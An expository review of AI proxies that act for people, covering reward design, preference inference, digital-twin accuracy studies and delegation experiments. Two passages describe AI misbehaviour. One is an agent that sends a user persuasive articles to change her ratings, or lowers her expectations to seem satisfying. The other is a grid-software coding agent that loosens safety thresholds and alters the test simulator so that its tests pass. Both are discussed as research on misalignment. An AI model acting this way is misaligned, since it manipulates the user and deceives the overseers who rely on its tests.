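| Temporal indifference | An earlier event may shrink her preferences between later outcomes, all in the same proportion, but can't reverse them | She prefers ten o'clock to four, unless she has promised Ben four |

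In the transport example, a taxi never makes Ana late, while a bus is cheaper but makes her late 15% of the time. That is over her limit, so she takes the taxi. Now suppose a colleague who is always punctual gives her a lift on half of all days, and she needs the taxi or the bus only on the others. With the bus she is late 7.5% of the time overall, which is within her limit, so she prefers the bus. Her preference changes even though the lift is the same whichever she chooses and the bus is as unreliable as before. Bowling and colleagues show that this can happen when a goal combines getting the best result with a limit on some average, as in "Get the best price, but upset no more than one seller in twenty."

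The first four conditions, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, guarantee a utility function over whole histories. A designer can turn this function into a reward by giving the agent the change in utility at each step, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone. A designer can easily account for the promise to Ben by including outstanding promises in the description of each step, so that the reward can be lower for breaking one.

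Ana's preference about her medical records is harder to express as a reward. Suppose a designer gives the discount a reward of 1 and a leak a reward of −1,000. The agent will then accept the discount whenever the chance of a leak is below about one in a thousand. A bigger penalty lowers that threshold but never removes it, so the agent will always accept some risk of a leak in exchange for the discount, which Ana would not do.

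Psychologists have found that people often act irrationally, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. They also allow the person with the preferences to observe things the agent can't. For example, Ana's reward could depend on how tired she feels after a meeting, if she reports it. The theorem doesn't establish whether her preferences meet the conditions.

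### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who takes an apple when two are left in the bowl, but takes nothing when only one is left. No reward function that depends only on what the guest takes fits both choices, because an apple would need a higher reward than nothing in the first case and a lower reward in the second.

The guest leaves the last apple only out of politeness, and a designer can repair the reward by including the effect on others. Suppose the reward is 1 for taking an apple and −2 for leaving someone else without one. The guest then takes an apple when two are left, because that gives 1 rather than 0, but leaves the last one, because taking it gives 1 − 2, or −1. These preferences meet all five of Bowling and colleagues' conditions, since a history can include how many apples there were and who went without.

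But the reward now describes a social situation, so someone must work out again in each new environment what counts as depriving others. In a shop, the same guest would buy the last apple without thinking of the next customer, but an agent with the repaired reward would leave it on the shelf. In an office where someone refills the bowl every hour, taking the last apple deprives nobody for long. If the agent is booking free hours in a meeting room instead, the designer has to decide whether taking the last hour is rude or just efficient.

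A designer could keep adding detail until the reward fits everything Ana has ever done, but a perfect fit may be useless. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that fits these purchases gives a score of 1 to exactly that sequence, but it doesn't help predict what the person will buy next.

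### Why behaviour doesn't identify preferences

Ana might leave the last apple because she is polite or because she dislikes apples. She might also want it but leave it because she wrongly believes that someone else wants it too. To infer her preferences from her choices, an observer has to know what kinds of mistake she makes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this precise. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", which is whatever turns her goals into actions, including her biases. Suppose Ana always accepts Ben's offer of four o'clock. Several pairs fit:

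| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Four o'clock | Well |
| Ten o'clock | She gives way to the first offer |
| Nothing in particular | She says yes out of habit |
| Anything except four o'clock | She reliably picks what she likes least |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. More observation can't help identify the reward, since they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Villin and Dimitrakakis avoided this problem in their work on altruism by assuming that people choose nearly as well as they can.

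Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that preferring simple explanations makes the problem worse. A program that treats Ana as wanting nothing, or as wanting to do exactly what she does, is barely longer than a description of what she does. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which she wants the reverse and always fails to get it. A proxy that adopted the opposite explanation would try to get her the slots she hates.

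They argue less rigorously that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, and they present this as a conjecture. One of their examples is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of one person's choices would have to include the size of every such effect on her. The results also depend on the programming language, since any explanation can be short in a contrived language.

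People infer one another's preferences and often agree about them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that don't come from observation. A designer has to give an agent such assumptions too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. If Ana takes the first offer on a busy day, an agent with this assumption would infer that she was saving effort, and it would learn more from choices she had thought about longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and judged it extremely difficult to put into practice.

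The agent could instead ask Ana what she wants, but her answer is also behavior. To learn from it, the agent has to assume that she knows what she wants and says so. An assistance game, in which she teaches the agent, also requires an assumption about how she teaches. Only a clone needs no such assumption, because it copies everything she does, including her mistakes.

### Choices that a person can't rank

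Sometimes a person has no preference between two options for even a perfect observer to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The options are good and bad in such different ways that the person may not be able to say which is better. The options need not be equally good, either. If Ana were indifferent between the job near her parents and the one abroad, an extra £500 a year for either would make her prefer it. If she still can't say which is better, she has a gap in her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps.

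A reward function scores every option, so it can't represent that a person is undecided between two of them. Suppose a reward model trained on Ana's emails gives a job near her parents 0.61 and a job abroad 0.60. The difference is noise, and Ana has not made up her mind and would want to make the choice herself. An agent that maximises this reward will still pursue the first job in every call and email, and may let the other offer lapse.

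Some decision theorists reply that the gap is the real fault, because it lets others exploit her. Suppose Ana holds the offer near her parents with the £500 bonus. She doesn't prefer it to the job abroad, so she may agree to swap. She doesn't prefer the job abroad to the first job without the bonus, so she may swap again and lose £500. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from recent decision theory that she should never accept an option worse than one she has already turned down. An agent with gaps can follow this rule if it keeps a record of the options it has given up, so the risk of exploitation alone is not a good reason to make a proxy rank every option.

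A designer can represent gaps in Ana's preferences by giving each option a range of values instead of one number, or by keeping separate scores for salary, family and career without adding them up. The agent can then recognise a hard choice and bring it to her. These methods need more data and offer less guidance, and an agent that finds most choices hard is of little use.

### Preferences that form in discussion

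Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing. In their model, a person first judges the options by separate standards, such as fairness and cost. She then, if she can, weighs these judgements against one another as the context requires, and decides. Her past decisions reflect earlier weighings, which may not apply to a new question.

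This is a particular difficulty for a proxy that takes someone's place in a discussion. The participants in Jarrett and colleagues' consensus study had each written an opinion before the proxies replaced them. Suppose instead that a proxy has to discuss a wealth tax for Ana before she has formed an opinion. She cares about fairness and worries that rich people will leave, and she might decide which matters more only after hearing Cleo, who has run a small company. The proxy has to guess what Ana would decide. If it keeps to a position inferred from her old emails, it leaves out any effect Cleo would have had on her. If it gives way, it concedes to an argument that has not persuaded Ana.

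No evaluator can check the guess, because the discussion that would have formed Ana's opinion didn't take place. Even if the proxy correctly guesses the opinion she would have formed, she hasn't formed it, so she receives a statement in her name that she still disagrees with. If Ben and Cleo send proxies too, the group can agree on a position that none of its members holds.

A designer might aim for the preferences Ana would have if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution for cases where people change their minds because they learn something. It doesn't cover someone who takes up an art and comes to love it, or adopts a new way of life, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. A more modest option for discussions is to have the proxy bring Cleo's argument back to Ana and let her answer before it commits her, though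 the proxy would then save her less time.

### Preferences that the agent can change

An agent that talks to Ana every day may also change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover this. It gives a person a set of possible reward functions, and the agent's actions affect which one she holds. The same event can therefore be good under her current reward function and bad under a later one.

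Suppose Ana's agent could either bargain hard and get two o'clock, which she scores at 0.5, or accept four o'clock and send her articles about the benefits of afternoon meetings until her score for four rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The second plan is much worse by her original scores but better by her later ones, and she will say she is satisfied. An agent that learns from her later ratings therefore has an incentive to send the articles.

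Always using Ana's original scores would remove this incentive, but the agent would keep pushing for mornings even after she had changed her mind for good reasons. The agent could instead act only when her old and new preferences agree, but then it would often do nothing. The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or make the agent too cautious to be practical.

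*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent that influences people on purpose. The agent estimates a person's trust, expectations and satisfaction and acts to improve them. Its reward has one part for the task and another for satisfaction. For instance, a robot might slow down to win back a user's trust. Tsoi and colleagues argue that agents influence people anyway, so modeling that influence is safer than ignoring it. They admit that an agent able to influence someone for the better can use the same means for the worse, a problem they call "influential inseparability".

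Their evidence so far is slight. Students steered a robot competently or incompetently, as instructed, and observers who didn't know the instructions rated its competence. The ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This shows that people can tell good driving from bad, but not that an agent can manage someone's satisfaction, let alone do so safely.

Satisfaction is also a risky goal for a negotiator, because it depends on expectations. Tsoi and colleagues mention that an agent might exceed low expectations to produce a pleasant surprise. Ana's agent could tell her to expect four o'clock at best and then announce that it got her two o'clock. Years of poor slots might also lower her expectations, without any deceit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on how people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. If Ana has stopped wanting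 mornings because she never gets them, an agent that faithfully pursues her current preferences will never ask for a morning slot.

### Optimising an approximate reward

Even if Ana has complete and stable preferences, any reward that a designer writes or learns will only approximate them, and a more capable agent may exploit the errors more thoroughly. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages occur when safety systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator to keep the tests passing. These changes earn it a high reward but create a high risk of a catastrophic blackout.

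The researchers ask how much a designer must tell an agent to avoid such results. They compare two agents that know nothing of her preferences. One acts without any knowledge of the world either, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other understands the world and skilfully pursues an unrelated goal, which is far worse. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the two. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

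- The reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.
- The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment and never updates it.
- The agent knows its environment and finds the best possible plan for the reward it has.
- The true value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, or about which outcomes the agent can reach.

In outline, the result is:

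information needed ≥ D ÷ attainability

Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. Attainability is the highest of these averages. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of pursuing an unrelated goal. Dividing by attainability accounts for the need for fallbacks, since the designer has to identify many good outcomes if any particular one is probably out of reach.

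The amount of information the designer must supply depends heavily on the assumed numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the figure for the unrelated goal is 0.001, and attainability is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the designer must supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. These figures are illustrative, and D gets that large only if acceptable outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

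The last assumption is also the least realistic for a person's preferences. If Ana likes ten o'clock, she probably likes quarter past ten. The researchers extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value and argue that the requirement can be just as large, but they still treat different groups as unrelated. The first assumption excludes rewards for the agent's own conduct, such as Tennant and colleagues' penalty for betraying a cooperator.

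Another of their theorems is more encouraging. It shows that however little the designer says, some approximate reward will make an agent do better than the ignorant, harmless one, provided its optimisation is weak enough and some of the actions that look equally promising to the ignorant agent are really better than others. It doesn't show how to find that reward or the right limit on optimisation, or how much better the agent would do. The researchers also leave open what happens if the designer keeps updating the reward, through feedback on the agent's actions or questions from the agent. They expect this to make the designer's task easier. A calendar agent that Ana corrects every week works this way.

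### Roles instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant because they have gaps, change, and have social content. They would instead align the assistant with the standards of its role, which are what people can agree a good assistant does. Such an assistant isn't overconfident about what its user wants. It helps with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse a request to harm someone else.

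They argue that developers already do something like this. When companies train language models on human ratings, the raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which reply they would like for themselves. The ratings are therefore evidence about a standard of good assistance, even though the companies call them preferences.

The role doesn't fully replace preferences. Ana's agent can learn from a standard of good assistance that it should ask before choosing between two jobs, but not whether she likes mornings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the assistant must still learn each user's preferences, as a separate task from learning how to help. They also leave the content of the role to society, and people may disagree about that as much as about slots. Their paper is a broad review with brief arguments, and they say they don't aim to prove any one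 claim decisively.

Defenders of rewards can answer most of this by limiting what they claim. A reward for booking meetings can leave out much of what Ana values, as long as it ranks the free hours next Thursday well enough that she is better off with the agent than without it. She can correct the ranking when it is wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant much of this. They think a single number is often adequate for tasks like shopping and travel planning, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and where a wrong reward does limited damage because the agent's reach is limited.

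This reply is convincing for the calendar because Ana can compare ten o'clock with two, and a bad booking wastes an hour of her time, which she will notice by Friday. It is much weaker for the choice between two jobs, which she may make only once and can't easily undo. Correction also requires Ana to still have her own view of what went wrong, and an agent that shapes her expectations can weaken the feedback meant to correct it.

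A designer also can't always get a general agent by joining narrow ones together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an agent with a separate reward for each context that tries to maximise the total. If shopping earns it more reward than scheduling, it has an incentive to steer Ana towards shopping, or towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Even if each reward described her preferences well within its own context, maximising the total would give the agent a preference about how she spends her day.

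## How closely models reproduce individual people

Instead of writing Ana's preferences down as a reward, a designer can give a language model a long record of what she has said about herself and ask it to predict what she would say next. Researchers often call such a model a digital twin. A proxy that copies Ana depends on these predictions, as does one that pursues her preferences but has to guess them from her record. Most tests of digital twins use surveys because it is easy to ask the person and the model the same question.

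### Agents built from interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the first of the large tests. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhoods to their views on policing. The researchers put each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The people and their agents then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later, the people answered them again.

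The repeat was necessary because people are not perfectly consistent. On average, they gave the same answer 81.25% of the time, so an agent could hardly be expected to do better. The agents matched the person's answer 68.85% of the time. Park and colleagues divide the second figure by the first to get a normalised accuracy:

68.85 ÷ 81.25 = 0.85

The agents were right on just over two-thirds of the questions, not 85%. Random answers would have been right 27% of the time, a normalised accuracy of 0.33. (The 61% agreement in Anthropic's book exchange is close to the agents' raw figure, but guessing there gives 50%.) Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, or roughly 58% before normalising. The interviews therefore closed almost half of the gap between that score and the person's own consistency. Most of that benefit remained when the researchers deleted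 80% of each transcript at random, which lowered the score only to 0.79.

Dividing an agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency can also make the agent look better than it is. Suppose Ana repeats 90% of her answers and Ben repeats 70%, and each has an agent that is right 63% of the time. Ana's agent scores 0.70 and Ben's scores 0.90, although they make the same number of mistakes. The score also counts every question equally, so much of an agent's score can come from questions that nearly everyone answers the same way.

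### Matching the average

Suppose four people say how much of £10 they would give to a stranger, and three sets of proxies try to predict their answers:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Average | Average error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | £1 | £3 | £5 | £7 | £4 | | |
| Proxies that all answer alike | £4 | £4 | £4 | £4 | £4 | £2 | undefined |
| Proxies with the answers reversed | £7 | £5 | £3 | £1 | £4 | £4 | −1 |
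| Proxies that are £2 too generous | £3 | £5 | £7 | £9 | £6 | £2 | 1 |

The reversed proxies match the group's average and its full range of answers, but each gives the wrong answer for the person it represents. A charity could use them to forecast total donations, but Ana's proxy would donate £6 more than she intended. The proxies that all give the same answer carry no information about how people differ, but their average error is only £2. The generous proxies have the same average error and rank the four people perfectly. A researcher therefore needs both the error and the correlation across people to tell whether proxies distinguish one person from another.

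### Twin-2K-500

In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues released Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building digital twins. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and finances. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that twins built from these answers were 72% accurate on questions held back for testing, which is 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers.

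*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) repeated that evaluation with a much simpler predictor, which uses the average of the other participants' answers to a question as its prediction for each person. It reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while the twins reached 89.0% by the same calculation. The simple predictor also outperformed language models in the paper's three other datasets. It only works for questions that other people have already answered, so it isn't a practical alternative to a twin. But it uses no information about Ana, so a good score on this evaluation is poor evidence that a twin represents her in particular.

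Ahn and colleagues then subtracted the average answer to each question to isolate how each person differs from other people. Because participants had answered some questions twice, the researchers could separate lasting differences from chance variation. About 61% of the variation was lasting, and the twins' predictions accounted for 5%.

Most of the lasting variation was specific to individual questions. Someone may like jazz more than most people do and coriander less, and a general description of her personality reveals neither. The twins captured about 10% of this variation, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%. The twins did far better on questions about policy preferences than on the rest.

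### The mega-study

Peng, Toubia and colleagues gave the twins a harder test by inviting the same participants to take part in 19 new studies. The studies had 1,784 participants in total and covered 164 preregistered outcomes on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each person, with that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error, with error expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person it represents answers 5 scores 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represent.

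| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model told 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model told the person's 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of additional answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographic facts alone, which was not statistically significant. They improved the correlation more, so the twins became better at ranking people but no better at matching each person's answers. A correlation of 0.197 still accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

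Peng and colleagues identify five distortions that may explain this:

- **Too little variety.** The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were closer to those of a model that knew only demographic facts than to those of the real person.
- **Uneven accuracy.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
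- **Slanted opinions.** Twins were more likely than their humans to say that people can be trusted, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- **Too much rationality.** Twins knew facts that their humans didn't, and avoided some common errors of reasoning.

These faults would matter to anyone who used a twin as a delegate. If Ana has unusual tastes, her twin will tend to represent them as more ordinary than they are. The proxies in Chen and colleagues' model did this when people told them little, but Ana's twin would do it even after she had answered 500 questions. A twin that trusts people more than she does might also believe a seller she would doubt, though the mega-study didn't test bargaining.

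The twins' rationality also depended on how well known the experiment was. Like people, they strongly tended to keep preselected options in a classic experiment, but they did not show this strong tendency in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included the classic result. A twin can therefore reproduce a well-known human bias without being able to predict when the person it represents will show it.

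Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found an extreme case in the original Twin-2K-500 data. In an experiment on whether the framing of a choice affects people's answers, the twins came fairly close to the average effect, with 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 for people. But among people who saw the same version of the question, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. Across all 12 experiments in the study, the median correlation was 0.028. This was a demanding test of individual prediction, because many of the tasks had little connection with the information the twins had about their humans.

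### Newer models and more data

The twins in these studies mostly used GPT-4.1 or its smaller version, which are old by current standards. So far, newer models have not reliably improved the results. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off still gave their best overall results, with a correlation of 0.232. Wang, Hunt and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, a subject they chose because a person's party should help to predict her answers. Newer models and fuller descriptions improved some measures, but didn't reliably let researchers survey fewer people.

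Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 made its twins vary more like a group of people, but made each twin a worse match for its own person. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on participants' earlier answers, the typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. However, Ahn and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model captured less than half as much of people's lasting reactions to particular questions as the original model did.

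The strongest results for recent models come from a 2026 revision of Park and colleagues' study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers gave it people's interviews, their survey answers or both, after removing the questions it had to predict. They also compared each agent's answers with those of a generic agent that knew nothing about the person:

| What the agent knew | Matched its own person | Matched the generic agent |
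|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 61% | 75% |
| Interview and survey answers | 73% | 64% |

People matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time. Agents given only demographic facts were closer to the generic agent than to the people they represented, much as in the mega-study. The richer record reversed this and reduced the differences in accuracy between education and income levels to no more than the differences in people's own consistency.

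Average answers also cannot explain the revision's results on personality. Guessing the average for everyone gave an error of 0.65 on a five-point scale, and so did agents with only demographic facts. Agents with the richer record had an error of 0.47. People's own answers differed by 0.30 two weeks later, so the richer record closed about half the gap between guessing the average and matching people as well as they matched themselves. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells simulations of people, and the revision was written after that, so an independent replication would be valuable.

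These studies probably disagree partly because their questions covered different subjects. Claude Opus 5.5 had to predict a person's social attitudes from a long conversation about her life and from her other attitudes. The interviews alone contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. The mega-study asked about new situations that often had little to do with the 500 questions. Consistent with this explanation, Ahn and colleagues' twins did best on policy. If this is right, Ana's twin could be good at predicting her views on a wealth tax but poor at predicting whether she would pay extra for a window seat on a train, unless she had mentioned train travel before.

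### Aiming only at the population

*Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2026) describes a way to build a set of agents whose combined answers match those of a population, without trying to reproduce individuals. The method first prompts a language model to play many invented characters with different values and habits of thought, favouring kinds of character whose answers vary. A statistical procedure then selects a small number of characters and weights their answers to fit the population's on some of the survey questions. The remaining questions test the result. The method needs no information about any real individual and costs about 80 cents per survey. On 14 rounds of the American Trends Panel, a large opinion survey, its average squared error on the test questions was 0.014.

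The agents in *Prompts to Proxies* are proxies for a public, and none of them is anybody's in particular. Very different sets of characters can even produce the same totals. Suppose 60% of people support a wealth tax and 50% support longer school days:

| Character | Weight in set A | Weight in set B |
|---|---|---|
| Supports both | 50% | 10% |
| Supports only the tax | 10% | 50% |
| Supports only longer school days | 0% | 40% |
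| Supports neither | 40% | 0% |

Both sets reproduce the two totals exactly. In set A, nine characters in ten give the same answer to both questions, while in set B only one in ten does. A pollster who needs only the totals can use either set. If the characters within each set had to negotiate a package of both policies, the two sets might reach quite different agreements, and no one could tell from the totals which agreement the public would have accepted.

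A model that becomes more accurate about individuals doesn't always become more accurate about the group, or the reverse. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports a case in which a model predicted one type of media user too often and another too rarely. With fuller profiles, both totals moved in the right direction and the overall distribution of answers came closer to the truth, but more of the individual predictions were wrong.

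The same problem arises with daily routines. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) compared simulated people with recordings of activity in an office. The simulations looked more accurate when the researchers averaged everyone's day before making the comparison. A model of the average office day could help decide how many meeting rooms to build, but Ana's calendar agent has to predict when Ana takes lunch.

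### Games with money at stake

Park and colleagues also had participants play five short economic games for real money. These games come closer than a survey to what a proxy does, because in a survey nobody reacts to the answer. In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide a sum with another, and in the trust game, one person sends money that the other may or may not return. The games also included the Prisoner's Dilemma and one about contributing to a common fund.

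In the original study, the agents' normalised correlation on the games was 0.66. The researchers calculated it across each person's choices, so an agent could score higher by knowing which games people are usually more generous in. Agents given interviews did not make significantly smaller errors than agents given demographic facts.

The revised study found the same with Claude Opus 5.5. If each game were played for £10, the average errors would be:

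| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | £3.90 |
| The average choice, for everyone | £2.80 |
| Agent with demographic facts | £2.70 |
| Agent with the interview | £2.80 |
| Agent with interview and survey answers | £2.90 |
| The person's own choice two weeks apart | £2.10 |

The record that made agents much better at predicting attitudes did not improve their predictions in games. Park and colleagues attribute this to the models being too rational, since they chose closer to the most profitable option than people did. Interviews may also capture what people say they value but not how they act when generosity costs them money. The researchers suggest adding a measure of each person's social value orientation, or records of what people actually do. The agents had limited room to improve in any case, because people's own choices changed by £2.10 on average.

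These games last only a move or two. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) examines a longer one, in which hundreds of players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours in a network. The researchers replaced the people in an earlier experiment with language models. The models had no data about individual participants, so the study tested whether they behaved like people in general.

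Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested nine models and chose the one whose overall level of cooperation was closest to people's. It reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average and the model in 29%, but people differed from one another far more, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points against 7. On a less regular network, the spreads were similar, at 16 and 15 points. The models also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done in the previous round. Making a fifth of the players choose at random improved some measures but did not remove this difference.

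A proxy in a negotiation depends on predicting this kind of response. To act as Ana would, it has to predict what she would do after Ben's agent refuses ten o'clock, and after the next refusal, and one wrong concession changes every offer that follows. A twin with a high survey score may well predict that Ana dislikes late meetings, which is useful to an agent that pursues her preferences and has another way to decide how to bargain. But the score is much weaker evidence that the twin would hold out for as long as she would, because she didn't have to respond to anyone in the survey.

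## Whether people delegate the choices they would make themselves

A designer can avoid guessing what Ana would do by letting her write the agent's instructions. If the agent follows them exactly, any difference between its choices and hers comes from the instructions. On Sunday, for example, she might tell it to refuse every meeting after noon, but on Thursday, with Ben waiting for a reply, she would have accepted one at four o'clock herself. Several experiments have compared what people tell an agent to do with what they do themselves.

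### People who programmed copies of themselves

Chalamish, Sarne and Kraus (2008), in *Programming Agents as a Means of Capturing Self-Strategy*, had 41 computer science students play four games at least 20 times each. The games were blackjack, a search for a cheap television in which every extra shop cost time, a series of bets with a 60% chance of winning, and a hunt for a space in a busy car park. The students then programmed an agent for each game without seeing the records of their own play. The researchers asked 27 of them to make the agent play as they had, and the other 14 to make it play as well as possible. They put each agent in the situations its maker had faced and counted how often it made the same move:

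| Game | Agents meant to copy | Agents meant to play well |
|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 78% | 75% |
| Television search | 70% | 69% |
| Betting | 52% | 41% |
| Parking | 77% | 82% |

Agents built to copy their makers matched their choices 69% of the time on average. Agents built to play well matched almost as often, and more often in the car park. Trying to copy the maker clearly improved the match only in the betting game. An agent can match its maker without reflecting anything personal about them, since some choices are nearly universal. Hardly anyone takes another card with 20 in blackjack, for example. Digital twins can similarly score well by giving the average answer.

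The betting game also shows why "play as well as possible" can be a poor instruction. A player starts with $100 and has ten rounds. Betting everything each time gives the highest average final balance, about $619, but more than 99% of the time the player ends with nothing. Few of the students who tried to play well programmed their agents to do this.

The students were also poor at predicting how closely their agents would match them. The correlation between predicted and actual match was 0.27 in blackjack and near zero in the other games. Those who copied themselves best in one game did no better than average in the others. Some students later looked at the records and revised their agents, which raised the match from 50% to 58% in betting and from 76% to 83% in parking, but barely changed it in the other two games. Ana might therefore write better instructions after reading her old replies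 than from memory.

None of these games required a player to treat anyone fairly. Other studies of "peer-designed agents", which ordinary users program to act for them, have included negotiations and other games between people. Their results are mixed, according to a review in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018). Some found no difference between people and their agents, but in one negotiation game people made tougher demands through agents than in person.

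Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon (2014) suggest in *Can Agent Development Affect Developer's Strategy?* that building an agent could improve people's own problem solving. If so, comparing an agent with its maker's earlier play may understate how well it represents her now, because building it has changed how she would play.

### Fairer through an agent

de Melo and colleagues ran four experiments of their own with people recruited online. Most used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to share 20 lottery tickets and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, neither gets anything. They also used a variant, the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps her share even after a refusal, so refusing is only a gesture. Participants thought they were playing with other people or those people's agents, but the responses came from a script. Their own agents did only what they had specified.

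| Task | Participants | Result | In person | Through an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a division | 197 | Tickets offered | 6.39 | 7.22 |
| Respond to an offer of 2 or 3 tickets | 198 | Offers accepted | 62% | 39% |
| The same, repeated | 300 | Offers accepted | 60% | 45% |
| Sell phones to a tough buyer | 96 | Deals reached | 44% | 23% |

When acting through agents, people made slightly more generous offers and refused unfair ones much more often. De Melo and colleagues count both as a greater concern for fairness, but refusing leaves the principal worse off, since someone who refuses two tickets gets none. In the phone sale, where a seller without a deal earned no tickets, participants who bargained in person lowered their demands by an average of 266 points out of a possible 760. Those who used agents, which they trained by responding to example offers, lowered theirs by only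 80 and reached about half as many deals.

Participants with agents were fairer even though they felt more distant from their counterparts, which usually makes people less fair. The third experiment included a group who had no agent but decided in advance which offers they would accept, from 0 tickets to 20. They accepted 46% of the unfair offers, almost the same as the 45% accepted through agents. Deciding in advance, rather than using an agent, therefore seems to have made people stricter. De Melo and colleagues think that someone who has to set a rule for every possible offer looks for a consistent principle, and fairness is an obvious one.

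An agent may also change how others treat its principal. In the first experiment, participants offered 7.27 tickets to a person and 6.34 to an agent acting for a person. If Ana sends an agent, she may give more and receive less than she would in person.

The same researchers then studied cooperation among self-driving cars in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019), using a social dilemma in which each driver could gain at the others' expense. The first experiment had 96 participants, each playing with three others (Pacific Standard, *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*). The whole series had 1,225 participants (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making*, 2019). People cooperated more when they programmed their cars than when they drove themselves.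 The researchers found that immediate selfish rewards were less prominent in people's minds when they were programming. Gratch says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had expected agents to make people more selfish.

People who program a car also commit themselves to a choice, but commitment can't be the whole reason they cooperated more in this game. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that people still cooperated more when they could reprogram their cars during the game, though they adjusted the programs to how others had behaved. Commitment may matter more in longer games.

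### A shared target

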